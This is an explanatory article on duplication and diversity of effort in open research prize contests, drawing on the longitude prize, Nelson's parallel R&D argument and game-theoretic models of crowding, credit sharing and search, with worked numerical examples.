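# Duplication and diversity of effort in open research prize contests

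## Prize contests and when repeated effort is useful

In an open research prize contest, an organiser such as a government, company or charity publishes a hard problem, offers a reward for solving it and lets anyone enter. Contestants may be individuals, teams or firms. They usually pay for most of their own research, and most win nothing.

Letina and Schmutzler, in *Inducing Variety*, observe that economists have written almost exclusively about how contests reward effort. But contestants also choose which approach to take, and the organiser has reason to care about that choice. If nobody knows which approach will succeed, fifty teams using the same one can all fail together. Having each team try a different approach may do no better, since a sound idea can fail with one team and succeed with another.

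Contests take two main forms. In a race, the organiser sets a standard and pays the first entry to meet it. In a tournament, the organiser sets a deadline and pays the best entry received by then. An architectural competition is a tournament because the client compares the submitted plans and picks the one it prefers. Terms for the two forms vary across the literature. Block (2023), in *Innovation Contests with Distinct Approaches*, reserves "innovation contest" for the race and "research contest" for the tournament, while Letina and Schmutzler use "innovation contest" for contests where the buyer compares finished results.

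### The longitude rewards

The best-known prize contest began in 1714, when the British Parliament offered money for a method of finding a ship's longitude, its east–west position, at sea. The Earth turns 15 degrees every hour, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at a fixed place such as Greenwich can work out the difference in longitude between them. The difficulty was knowing Greenwich time in the middle of an ocean. Royal Museums Greenwich's *An Act for Providing a Publick Reward* offers the "First Author or Authors" of a method £10,000 for accuracy to one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. In the terms above, this was a race with three standards instead of one.

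Parliament did not specify a method, but the likely candidates were already known. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Copy of Sir Isaac Newton's opinion on methods for determining longitude*, Newton told a committee that June that a navigator might use an accurate watch, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or the position of the Moon. Each of these is an approach, a distinct method that several contestants may share. An attempt is one contestant's try at one approach. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, made four attempts at the watch approach between about 1730 and 1759, building the marine timekeepers now known as H1 to H4. Tobias Mayer, a German map-maker, attempted the Moon approach by compiling tables of the Moon's motion, from which a navigator could read off the time.

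A note added to Newton's opinion in January 1742 names twelve experts who agreed that the watch would be the best method. They long seemed right, and Harrison was the only serious contender for some twenty years, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*. By the 1760s the lunar method had caught up. The Board of Longitude, which judged the rewards, sent both methods to Barbados for trial in 1763–64, and Harrison's watch, H4, kept time within the strictest limit in the Act. The Board then recommended paying Harrison £10,000 once he had explained how H4 worked, and the rest once other makers could copy it. He disputed these terms for years. Mayer's widow received £3,000, according to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*.

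The contest ended with two working approaches, but sources disagree about how much the prize contributed. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) credits the Board's smaller development grants far more than the headline sum, and notes that the commissioners spent 23 years rejecting more than a hundred weak proposals before they first met. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, argue that the prize attracted key inventors, while progress payments financed their research. The case illustrates diversity, the spread of attempts over different approaches, but is weak evidence that a prize produces it.

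### What people mean by duplication

The word "duplication" covers situations that differ considerably in their value to an organiser. In one, two contestants submit the same idea, and the second entry adds almost nothing. This is also the easiest kind of repetition to count in a real contest, because it is visible in the entries.

Two contestants may instead pursue the same approach independently. Robert Hooke studied sea clocks in the 1660s and, according to MacTutor, concluded that the difficulties were almost impossible to overcome. Harrison tried the same approach some sixty years later and succeeded. Hooke's failure was evidence against sea clocks, but it was not conclusive.

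Finally, contestants may reach the same result by different routes. For example, a chronometer and a set of lunar tables both give the time at Greenwich. An organiser who fears that one route is a dead end will want this kind of duplication, because the contestants are not repeating each other's research.

Duplication here means two or more attempts at the same approach. It is wasteful only when the extra attempt adds less than the same effort would add elsewhere.

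### What a second attempt adds

Block's model calculates the value of an extra attempt from two probabilities. The viability of an approach, P, is the probability that it can work at all. If it can't, no amount of skill will make it succeed. A contestant can still fail with a viable approach, so the success rate, λ, is the probability that one attempt succeeds given that the approach is viable. The model assumes that once the viability of an approach is fixed, attempts at it succeed or fail independently.

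Suppose k contestants attempt the same approach. If it is viable, each of them fails with probability 1 − λ, so all of them fail with probability (1 − λ)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − λ)^k. If it is a dead end, nobody succeeds. The overall chance of a success is therefore

P(1 − (1 − λ)^k).

The term in brackets approaches 1 as k grows but cannot exceed it, so the whole expression cannot exceed P. Adding contestants does not make an approach more viable.

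If P = λ = 1/2, one attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. Two attempts at the same approach raise the probability of at least one success to 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and ten raise it to just under 1/2, the limit for a single approach. If a second approach has the same P and λ, and its viability is independent of the first's, one attempt at each gives 1 − (3/4 × 3/4) = 7/16. Reaching that probability with a single approach takes three attempts.

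The second attempt at the same approach still raises the chance of success by 1/8. If a solution is worth £1 million to the organiser and each attempt costs £100,000, the second attempt is worth £125,000 on average, which justifies its cost. A third would add only 1/16, or £62,500, which is less than it costs. If the second contestant had tried the other approach instead, the gain would have been 3/16, or £187,500. The duplication is therefore wasteful when an equally good alternative is available, even though it more than covers its cost.

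Repeating an approach can be better than trying a different one if the alternative is unlikely enough to succeed. A second attempt matters only if the first one fails, and a failure makes it less likely that the approach is viable. In the example, the first attempt fails three times in four. Two thirds of those failures happen because the approach is a dead end, and one third happen by chance although the approach is viable. One failure therefore lowers the probability that the approach is viable from 1/2 to 1/3, and a further attempt succeeds with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the two approaches cost the same, an organiser who could assign the second contestant should send them to a different approach if its chance of success on a single attempt is above 1/6, and otherwise back to the same one.

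How fast the value of repetition falls depends on how closely successes within the approach go together. Block measures this with the correlation coefficient ρ between the successes of two contestants on the same approach, which works out as

ρ = (λ − Pλ) / (1 − Pλ).

If the approach is certain to be viable, P = 1 and ρ = 0, so attempts succeed or fail independently. If a viable approach never fails, λ = 1 and ρ = 1, so a second attempt adds nothing because it always has the same result as the first. In general, a second attempt raises the chance of success by Pλ(1 − Pλ)(1 − ρ). For a given Pλ, this gain falls linearly as ρ rises. Each of the three approaches in this table gives a single contestant a one-in-four chance of success.

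| Viability P | Success rate λ | Correlation ρ | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 25% | 43.8% | 57.8% | 94.4% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 25% | 37.5% | 43.8% | just under 50% |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The differences between the rows matter a great deal to an organiser with ten contestants, even though a contestant working alone would have no reason to prefer one row to another.

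Both independence assumptions are somewhat optimistic. Two teams with the same training may fail at the same step of a viable approach, so the second team adds less than the formula implies. Different approaches can also share a weakness. In 1714, finding longitude from the Moon and finding it from Jupiter's moons were separate methods, but both required someone to take measurements of the sky from a rolling deck. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Solutions* reports that Christopher Irwin built a chair to steady the observer, but that the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne tried it at sea in 1761 and found it worse than useless.

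### Choosing among different results

So far we have assumed that a solution either works or doesn't and that a second success adds no value, which suits a race. In a tournament, entries differ in quality, and the organiser can look at them all before choosing. The gain from being able to pick the best of several results once they are known is called option value.

Suppose an approach yields a solution worth either 4 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 7. If two entries come from independent approaches, the better one is worth 10 with probability 3/4 and 4 otherwise, for an average of 8.5. The gain of 1.5 is the option value of the second entry. If both entries came from the same approach, and the approach alone determined quality, they would be equally good and the average would stay at 7. Letina and Schmutzler treat this option value as the reason to want variety. They also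 find that a fixed-prize tournament, whose prize does not depend on the winner's margin, induces no variety in their model.

Even in a race, a second solution can be worth having if it uses a different method. Marine chronometers were at first very expensive, and the lunar method gave navigators a cheaper way to find their longitude.

### Nelson's case for parallel research

The modern argument for running several research efforts at once comes from a 1961 article by Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the article's central example. The Air Force wants a new fighter and does not know which design will turn out well. Building a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design (probability 0.4) needs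 another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one (probability 0.6) needs $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two different prototypes, the Air Force pays $20 million at the start, but the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force another $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

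Scherer, who had worked on the same problem in the 1960s, objects that Nelson left out the obvious alternative of trying the designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, build a second only if the first is poor, and build a third only if the second is also poor, accepting the third whatever its quality. This would cost less than any parallel plan but take much longer.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost with delay at $1m a month |
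|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two in parallel | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three in parallel | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Up to three in series | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

The objection limits Nelson's result but does not overturn it. On these figures, two parallel prototypes beat the series plan once a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. Scherer reaches a similar but more general conclusion that the larger the benefits that depend on a solution, the more approaches are worth running in parallel. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier RAND memorandum, lists the conditions that favour parallel work: a large technical advance, real doubt about which alternative is best, and prototypes that are cheap relative to the finished system.

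The wartime search for a way to produce fissionable material for an atomic bomb met all of these conditions except perhaps cheapness. The US authorities began with five methods, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four into production. Scherer notes that the experts' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled its plant less than a year later.

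Nelson's argument supports diversity of effort, and supports duplication only to the extent that chance affects the results of separate attempts at the same approach. The prototypes in the example are different designs, and the saving comes from the chance that one is good when the other is poor. If the Air Force had built two prototypes of a single design, certain to be of the same type, it would have spent $100 million and still waited the full 58 months.

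### What contestants choose and what the organiser would choose

The Air Force in Nelson's example decides how many designs to build and which ones, but the organiser of an open contest cannot do the same because contestants choose their own approaches. They often choose from the same list. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes that many possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem "are publicly known".

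An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing only their own. The social optimum is the allocation of attempts that maximises the expected value of the result minus the cost of the research. An equilibrium may not be socially optimal.

Suppose two contestants compete for £100,000, which they split if both succeed. Approach A has P = λ = 1/2, as before, so one attempt at it succeeds a quarter of the time. Approach B succeeds one time in five, independently of A, and costs the same to try. If both contestants work on A, each can expect £18,750. A contestant who switched to B while the other stayed on A could expect only £17,500. A is the better choice whatever the other contestant does, so the only equilibrium is for both to work on A. The chance that at least one of them solves the problem is then 37.5%, compared with 40% at the social optimum, where one contestant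 works on each approach.

A contestant's earnings on A include half a prize when the rival also succeeds. Contestants are right to count this money, but the organiser gains nothing from a second solution.

Small changes in B's chance of success remove the conflict. If B succeeds one time in four, one contestant chooses A and the other B, and if it succeeds only one time in ten, both choose A. The organiser would want the same choices in each case. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* similarly concludes that some duplication among competing firms is justified because it makes success more likely, but that competition may still produce too much of it. An organiser who can set the prize and the rules but cannot assign the work needs to know when contestants' own incentives will produce the spread of attempts the organiser wants.

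## Why contestants crowd onto the most promising approach

Block works out when contestants in a race will crowd onto one approach although the organiser would rather they spread out. The contestants are identical, and each makes one attempt or stays out. They all know every approach's cost, viability P and success rate λ. The organiser gains nothing from a second solution. The simplest version has a single period, and everyone who succeeds gets an equal share of one prize, whichever approach they used. Block treats this as the most common way to run such a contest, and also as a model of a market that successful firms divide between them.

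### Two contestants and one shared prize

In Block's first example, an attempt at approach A succeeds with probability 2/3 and an attempt at approach B with probability 1/4. Both cost the same, and the prize is large enough that two contestants want to enter. These probabilities are overall chances of success, Pλ, so A's success rate λ can be anywhere from 2/3 to 1.

Suppose the first contestant works on A, which gives them a 2/3 chance of success. If the second works on B, they have a 1/4 chance of success and split the prize if the first also succeeds, so they can expect 1/4 × (1 − 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/6 of the prize. If the second works on A instead, they have a 2/3 chance of success. Their success would mean that A is viable, so the first would also succeed with probability λ, and the second can expect 2/3 × (1 − λ/2) of the prize. Even when λ = 1 and the two always succeed together, this is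 1/3, twice their expected share from B, so both contestants choose A.

The second contestant helps the organiser only by succeeding when the first fails. The probability of this is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 if the second contestant works on B, and 2/3 × (1 − λ) if they work on A. The second contestant is therefore more useful on B when λ is above 7/8.

| Success rate λ of A | Viability P of A | Second contestant's expected share on A | Expected share on B | Chance of a solution, both on A | Chance of a solution, one on each |
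|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 44.4% | 16.7% | 88.9% | 75% |
| 3/4 | 8/9 | 41.7% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 75% |
| 7/8 | 16/21 | 37.5% | 16.7% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 75% |

In the top two rows, the organiser prefers that both contestants choose A. In the bottom row, crowding cuts the chance of a solution from 3/4 to 2/3, yet neither contestant gains by switching. With λ = 1, the second contestant would switch only if B's chance of success were above 1/2. If it is just below 1/2, both stay on A and the organiser gets a 67% chance of a solution, when splitting would give almost 83%.

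Block also gives a general condition. Let d be the proportion by which B's chance of success falls short of A's, and let ρ be the correlation between successes on A. Crowding harms the organiser when

d < ρ < d × (2 − P_Aλ_A) / (1 − P_Aλ_A).

In this example d = 5/8 and the upper limit is 2.5. No correlation can exceed 1, so any correlation above 5/8 causes a loss. In the earlier example, where A succeeded one time in four and B one time in five, the limits are 0.2 and about 0.47, and the correlation of 1/3 lies between them. If that correlation had been above 0.47, the contestants would have chosen different approaches without prompting, because they would too often have both succeeded on A and had to share the prize equally.

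### How a larger prize can lower the chance of success

Crowding can also do damage when successes are independent, if some approaches are faster than others. In Block's second example, both approaches are certain to be viable. Approach A gives its result in the first period and succeeds half the time, while approach B gives its result in the second period and succeeds two times in three. There are two possible contestants, and the first success takes the whole prize. Suppose either approach costs £30,000, paid at the start. What the contestants do then depends on the size of the prize.

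| Prize | Who enters | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below £45,000 | Nobody | 0 |
| £45,000 to £60,000 | One contestant, on B | 2/3 |
| £60,000 to £80,000 | One contestant, on A | 1/2 |
| Above £80,000 | Both contestants, on A | 3/4 |

With a prize of £50,000, a lone contestant on B expects £33,333, which covers the cost. A lone contestant on A would expect only £25,000, which doesn't, so nobody tries A. If the organiser raises the prize to £70,000, a lone contestant on A expects £35,000, and A becomes worth trying. A contestant on B now wins only if A has already failed, and expects £70,000 × 1/2 × 2/3 = £23,333, which is too little to justify trying B. A second contestant on A would expect £26,250 and also stays out. Raising the prize by £20,000 therefore reduces the chance of a solution from 2/3 to 1/2.

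A still larger prize brings in a second contestant, who also works on A. The chance of a solution is then 3/4, compared with 8/9 if both had worked on B. Block proves that, with an unlimited supply of contestants, the number working on B falls to zero as the prize grows. With a prize of £300,000, nine contestants work on A, and a contestant on B could win only if all nine failed, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening. The nine are very likely to produce a solution, but they spend £270,000 in total, and six attempts at B would have given a slightly higher chance for £180,000.

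The problem comes from paying whoever succeeds first. If the organiser waited until the end of the second period and divided £70,000 among everyone who had succeeded by then, both contestants would choose B, and the chance of a solution would be 8/9. However, this would not help an organiser who needs the answer quickly.

### Assigning contestants and pricing approaches

An organiser who could assign contestants would need a way to find the best allocation. Block proposes a greedy rule in which the organiser assigns contestants one at a time, each where they add most to the expected value of the result net of cost, and stops when no further attempt is worth its cost.

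The first example, with P = 3/4 and λ = 8/9 for A and P = λ = 1/2 for B, illustrates this. A solution is worth £1 million and each attempt costs £50,000, so an attempt must raise the chance of a solution by at least five percentage points to justify its cost.

| Contestant | Gain in chance if sent to A | Gain in chance if sent to B | Decision | Chance of a solution so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 points | 25.0 points | A | 66.7% |
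| 2 | 7.4 points | 8.3 points | B | 75.0% |
| 3 | 5.6 points | 4.2 points | A | 80.6% |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 3.2 points | Neither | 80.6% |

The best allocation puts two contestants on A and one on B. Block proves that the greedy rule always finds the optimum in a single period if all approaches cost the same, which might be roughly true where most of the expense is a standard test such as a clinical trial. The rule can fail when costs differ. Suppose a solution is worth 10, one approach is certain to work and costs 1, and another works 80% of the time and costs 0.1. The greedy rule puts the first contestant on the certain approach and stops, for a net gain of 9. At least one of two attempts at the cheaper approach would succeed 96% of the time, for a net gain of 9.4.

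Contestants in an open contest choose their own approaches. With a single shared prize of £210,000, three contestants enter and all choose approach A. The chance of a solution is 74.9%, and the organiser pays out about £157,000 on average.

Block's remedy is a separate prize for each approach, which only contestants on that approach share. If the organiser wants n attempts at an approach, and each costs c, the prize should be slightly more than

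n × c / (probability that at least one of the n attempts succeeds).

Two attempts at A succeed at least once with probability 20/27, so its prize is £135,000. One attempt at B, the less promising approach, succeeds with probability 1/4, so its prize is larger, at £200,000. Each contestant just covers their costs. The average payout is £150,000 plus the small margin, and the chance of a solution rises to 80.6%. A third contestant on A would expect to win about £33,700 and a second on B £37,500, both less than the cost of trying. Block proves that this allocation is the only equilibrium, apart from which contestants try which approach.

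To use the formula, an organiser must list the approaches before the contest begins and know P, λ and the cost for each. They must also be able to tell which approach a winning entry used. An organiser could plausibly do this for vaccines, which fall into recognised types. It is much harder when the organiser hopes for ideas that nobody has thought of, because an unlisted approach has no prize.

If contestants put B's chance of success at 24% when the organiser assumed 25%, the £200,000 prize attracts nobody. The organiser can reduce this risk by offering a larger prize, which in this example could rise to about £266,000 before a second contestant joined.

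It is efficient for everyone to stop once somebody has succeeded, so the organiser would like to cancel the prizes for slow approaches after an early success. But this rule can give contestants a reason to leave the fast approach. In Block's example with three contestants, the one on the fast approach gains by moving to the slow one, because their early success can then no longer cancel the slow approach's prize. Raising the fast approach's prize enough to prevent this move attracts an unwanted third contestant. The problem disappears if the solution is valuable enough and there are enough contestants.

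### Researchers who share credit

Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, study a scientific community with many projects, whereas Block's organiser has one problem. Each researcher picks a project, and those who succeed at the same one share its credit equally. The community benefits from every completed project. An organiser who posts several problems at once is in a similar position.

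Suppose there are ten researchers and ten projects, and any attempt succeeds. One project is worth £100,000 and the other nine are worth £9,900 each. If all ten researchers work on the large project, each earns £10,000, and nobody gains by switching to a smaller one. Together they produce £100,000 of value, but they would have produced £189,100 if each had taken a different project.

Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, report Kleinberg and Oren's result that the best allocation of researchers to projects is worth at most twice as much as the worst equilibrium, so crowding loses at most half the attainable value. The argument is simple when every attempt succeeds. The best allocation assigns a different researcher to each project that the equilibrium neglects. That researcher could have switched to the neglected project and kept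 all the credit, so they must already earn at least as much as it is worth. The researchers' earnings add up to the value of the projects they complete, so the neglected projects cannot be worth more than the completed ones.

A similar argument limits the loss from crowding in Block's one-period contest. Each contestant's expected share of the prize is at least what their attempt adds to the chance of a solution, and the shares add up to the total chance of a solution. For a fixed number of contestants, a shared prize therefore gives at least half the best possible chance. This is a weak guarantee for an organiser who cares a great deal about the result.

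One of the two remedies Kleinberg and Oren offer is to reward projects out of proportion to their importance. In the example, the organiser could cut the reward for the large project to £19,000. Two researchers there would earn £9,500 each, less than the £9,900 available elsewhere, so only one would stay and the other nine would spread out. Collet and Korman point out that the organiser has to know how many researchers there are to set these rewards. In an open contest, the organiser must usually announce the prize before knowing who will enter.

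The other remedy is to divide credit unequally among people who have done the same thing. Sociologists have long complained that famous scientists receive more than their share of credit, a pattern that Robert Merton named the Matthew effect. Kleinberg and Oren show that such unfairness can make a community more productive.

In an extreme version, the organiser ranks the contestants in advance and gives the whole prize to the highest-ranked one who succeeds. In Block's first example, the lower-ranked contestant is then paid only when the other fails. Their expected share of the prize is 2/3 × (1 − λ) on A and 1/12 on B, which are the quantities the organiser wants them to compare. They move to B when λ exceeds 7/8, and the organiser does not need to know λ. However, contestants near the bottom of the ranking may not enter. Block rules out such schemes by requiring a contest to treat contestants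 alike.

Neither remedy is complete. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) notes that Kleinberg and Oren also identify cases in which the credit system has too few adjustable parts to produce the efficient allocation, and that Kleinberg and Oren's model leaves out time. Differences in ability make the right rewards harder to calculate. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) notes that in a one-shot game where people with different aptitudes choose tasks, rewards that achieve the optimum exist, but finding them is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

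### Clustering in design contests

Contestants can crowd together even when there are very many possible approaches. Erat and Krishnan (2012), in *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, model a firm that puts an open-ended design problem to outsiders. They find that contestants cluster in particular regions of the space of possible designs, and offer this as an explanation for the clustering seen in real design contests. Extra contestants do little to broaden the search. Its breadth grows only with the logarithm of their number, so each doubling of the number of contestants widens it by about the same amount.

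Sharing a prize is enough to make contestants crowd onto the most promising design, even in a very simple setting. Suppose exactly one design will turn out to be right, and everyone who chose it splits the prize equally. The first design has a 1/2 chance of being right, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. With ten contestants, six choose the first design, three the second and one the third. Each contestant on the first design has a 1/2 chance of winning a sixth of the prize, which averages 1/12 of the prize. Moving alone to the fourth design would reduce that average to 1/16.

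| Contestants | Designs tried | Chance that the right design is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 93.8% |
| 40 | 5 | 96.9% |
| 80 | 6 | 98.4% |

Ten contestants on ten different designs would have included the right one 99.9% of the time.

These examples treat contestants as equally able to pursue any approach, which exaggerates crowding when their skills differ. *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers* (Protopappas and Rietzke, 2025) models two suppliers whose costs rise the further they move from their own specialism. The suppliers never end up with the same approach. If their specialisms are far enough apart and neither has an advantage, a well-chosen fixed prize gives the buyer the best possible outcome. Crowding is therefore a greater danger among contestants with the same training and tools.

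### Rivalry between contestants on the same approach

The discussion so far has assumed that contestants who succeed together divide the prize peacefully. In *Search duplication in research and design spaces*, Konrad (2014) replies to Erat and Krishnan that these contestants may instead have to fight over the prize, through lobbying, bribery or competition at the patent office. Such a fight causes rent dissipation, the loss of a prize's net value through the costs of competing for it. Konrad finds that the fight can restore full efficiency rather than add to the waste from duplication, whether contestants choose their approaches at the same time or in turn.

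Suppose a solution lies in one of two places, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and anyone who looks in the right place finds it. If two contestants would share the prize equally, both search the likelier place, because each expects 35% of the prize there and only 30% in the other. They then have a 30% chance of missing the solution, which they would be certain to find if they split up. Now suppose that two finders would dispute the prize and each keep only 40% of it after legal fees. The second contestant would expect 28% of the prize in the likelier place and 30% in the other, and so would search the other. Only one of them could then find the solution, so there would be no dispute and no legal fees.

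*Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* (Bavly, Heller and Schreiber, 2020) gives two conditions that together guarantee an efficient equilibrium in a one-shot search. Each contestant must rank the places in the same order as society does, and must prefer searching any place alone to sharing another or not searching at all. The result holds even if contestants have different private hints about where the prize is. In the example, the preference for searching alone fails under equal sharing and holds when each finder keeps 40% of the prize. This condition is very hard to meet when some places are long shots. For a contestant to prefer a 1% chance alone to sharing the place with a 70% chance, the fight over the prize would have to leave each finder with less than a seventieth of it.

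The example also assumes that a second searcher in the same place is useless. If attempts can fail by chance, rivalry may spread contestants too widely. In Block's first example, with λ = 0.8 for A, suppose that contestants who both succeed on A compete until neither gains anything from the prize, while contestants who succeed by different approaches still share it. The second contestant expects 13.3% of the prize on A and 16.7% on B, and so chooses B. The chance of a solution is then 75%, compared with 80% if both had tried A.

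A more serious problem is that contestants may not know where the others are going. Collet and Korman study this case by assuming that all contestants choose at random with the same probabilities. Suppose there are two sites, worth £100,000 and £50,000, and the organiser gains the value of each site that somebody visits. If two contestants could coordinate, they would visit one site each and the organiser would gain £150,000.

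| What each contestant gets if both choose the same site | Probability of choosing the larger site | Average value found |
|---|---|---|
| Half its value | 1 | £100,000 |
| Nothing | 2/3 | £116,667 |
| A loss equal to half its value | 5/9 | £114,815 |

Collet and Korman prove that paying nothing to contestants who choose the same site produces the best result possible without coordination, and that no other rule of this kind does so for every set of site values. Penalties harsher than this drive too many contestants to the poorer sites. The proof supports Konrad's idea that sharing an approach should not be rewarded.

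Contestants still choose the same site five times in nine when doing so earns them nothing. If they earn nothing because they spend the whole reward fighting over it, the fights use up £50,000 on average. That leaves £66,667 of the £116,667 they find, compared with £100,000 under peaceful sharing. Rivalry that uses up resources therefore helps only if contestants can usually avoid each other, for example by choosing in turn. An organiser could create the same incentive without the fighting by refusing to pay when two successful entries use the same approach. But valid solutions would then go unpaid, and a contestant could cancel a rival's prize by copying the rival's approach.

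## Search over time: dead ends, secrecy and coordination

So far each contestant has chosen one approach and kept to it. But research usually takes months or years, and contestants can switch approaches when the first one disappoints. Anyone who knows of a failed attempt then has a better idea of where to look next. Whether contestants benefit from each other's failures depends on what they can see.

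### When past choices are visible

*Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) analyses a race between two firms. In each period, each firm works on one of two approaches and can see the other's past choices. Exactly one approach is viable, but finding the solution may take several attempts. A firm that succeeds alone takes the whole reward. If both succeed in the same period, competition between them leaves neither with a profit. *Coordination, Duplication of Efforts, and the Role of Public Information in R&D* (Khovanskaya and Sonin, 2007) retells one of the real cases behind this assumption, the race between Lockheed and Douglas in the 1960s to build a wide-bodied jet with three engines. It ended in a draw, and both companies lost money.

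*The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011) describes a trade-off for competing firms. A firm that chooses a different approach from its rival avoids making the same discovery at the same time, but it may leave the rival alone on the right approach.

Suppose that only one of two approaches is viable, A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%. They cost the same, and an attempt at the viable one succeeds half the time. If one contestant works on A, the second has a 20% chance of winning alone on B and a 15% chance on A, so they choose B. The organiser would also prefer B, because the second contestant raises the chance of a solution by these same amounts. If A's viability were 70%, the figures would be 15% on B and 17.5% on A, and both the contestant and the organiser would prefer A. If both contestants then tried A and failed, and each saw the other's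 result, they would know that A's viability had fallen to about 37% and would do better if one of them switched to B.

Chatterjee and Evans find that the equilibrium is efficient if the approaches differ only in their probability of being right. This result depends on the contestants gaining nothing if they succeed simultaneously. If they split the prize instead, both choose A even in the 60% case, as in the earlier examples of shared prizes. The chance of a solution in the first period then falls from 50% to 45%.

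Efficiency can also fail when the approaches differ in cost. Suppose the contest lasts two periods, the solution is worth £100,000, attempts at A are free and each attempt at B costs £4,000.

| Viability of A and B | Social optimum | Equilibrium | Chance of a solution in either case | Expected research cost: optimum | Expected research cost: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | Both on A, then both on B | One on each, twice | 75% | £4,400 | £6,000 |
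| 25%, 75% | One on each, then both on B | Both on B, then one on each | 78% | £8,000 | £9,750 |

In each row the contestants make the same four attempts in a different order, so the chance of a solution doesn't change. Starting with the free attempts is cheaper, because an early success makes the costly ones unnecessary. But a contestant who puts off an attempt at B may lose the prize to a rival in the next period. In the first row, if each contestant is equally likely to end up on either approach in the second period, a contestant whose rival starts on A expects about £27,500 from starting on B and £22,800 from starting on A. In both rows the contestants turn to the expensive approach too early, so there is too little duplication in the first period when A is more likely to succeed, and too much when B is.

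The example fits later results on the model. Matros and Smirnov (2016) note in *Duplicative search* that when costs differ, there is an equilibrium in which firms search the expensive project too often. According to Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, whether firms explore an approach too much or too little depends on their initial beliefs.

Differences in ability can also make search inefficient. In Das and Klein's model, two firms choose between an established method and an unproven one, and each sees the other's choices. If the firms are equally good at using the new method, the equilibrium maximises their joint profit. If one is better at it, and the first to succeed gets more than half the reward, the weaker firm stays on the new method for longer than would maximise joint profit.

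### Searching the same ground

A contestant who sees what a rival did last month still doesn't know what the rival is doing now. Matros and Smirnov model this problem as a search for treasure on an island. The treasure is equally likely to be anywhere, and every acre costs the same to search. In each period, two contestants decide how much of the remaining ground to search, then see which ground the other has covered. If both find the treasure at the same time, neither gets anything, and both still pay their search costs.

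Suppose the treasure is worth £100,000 and searching the whole island costs £30,000. One contestant alone could search all of it and keep £70,000. With two who choose their ground independently, a contestant who searches a share s of the island finds the treasure with probability s, and keeps it if the rival has not searched the same spot. If the rival searches a share t, the contestant's expected profit is

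s × (£100,000 × (1 − t) − £30,000).

The term in brackets does not contain s, so the contestant's best choice depends only on t. If t is below 70%, each acre is worth more than it costs, so the contestant should search the whole island. If t is above 70%, they should search none of it. The contestant is willing to search part of the island only if t is exactly 70%, so both search 70% in the only symmetric equilibrium. The term in brackets is then zero, so each contestant's expected profit is also zero. Each spends £21,000 for a 21% chance of finding the treasure alone.

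A contestant gains nothing by waiting until the search area is smaller. After one unsuccessful period, only 9% of the island remains, and searching it would cost £2,700. But each contestant now searches 97.3% of what is left, and the expected profit is again zero. Since the next period is never worth anything, each period has the same solution as a one-period contest. Matros and Smirnov use this argument to prove that the equilibrium is the only symmetric one in which choices depend only on how much ground is left.

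This is complete rent dissipation, because the contestants' costs equal their expected winnings. The result changes if the contestants can coordinate even slightly. Matros and Smirnov use a number α between 0 and 1 for the share of the overlap that contestants avoid. With α = 1/4, the overlap is a quarter smaller than it would be by chance.

| Coordination α | Share searched by each | Share searched by both | Share searched by at least one | Expected profit of each |
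|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 49% | 91% | £0 |
| 1/4 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% | £13,333 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 100% | £35,000 |

Two partial searches can cover the whole island if there is any coordination, but without it some overlap is unavoidable and some ground is always left unsearched. When α = 1/4 and the rival searches two thirds of the island, a contestant can win only by searching the remaining third. Searching two thirds is enough to cover that third, and searching more adds cost without raising the chance of winning. Each contestant therefore stops at two thirds, while still making a profit.

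In general, each player searches a share 1/(1 + √α) of the island, provided the island is small enough to finish in one period. For α = 1/4, the island is small enough whenever a complete search costs less than a third of the prize. Matros and Smirnov leave open what happens under partial coordination when the search takes longer than one period. *Treasure game*, which also covers contests with more than two players, finds that when players can see each other's searches, they search small islands too much but free ride on each other's efforts on large ones.

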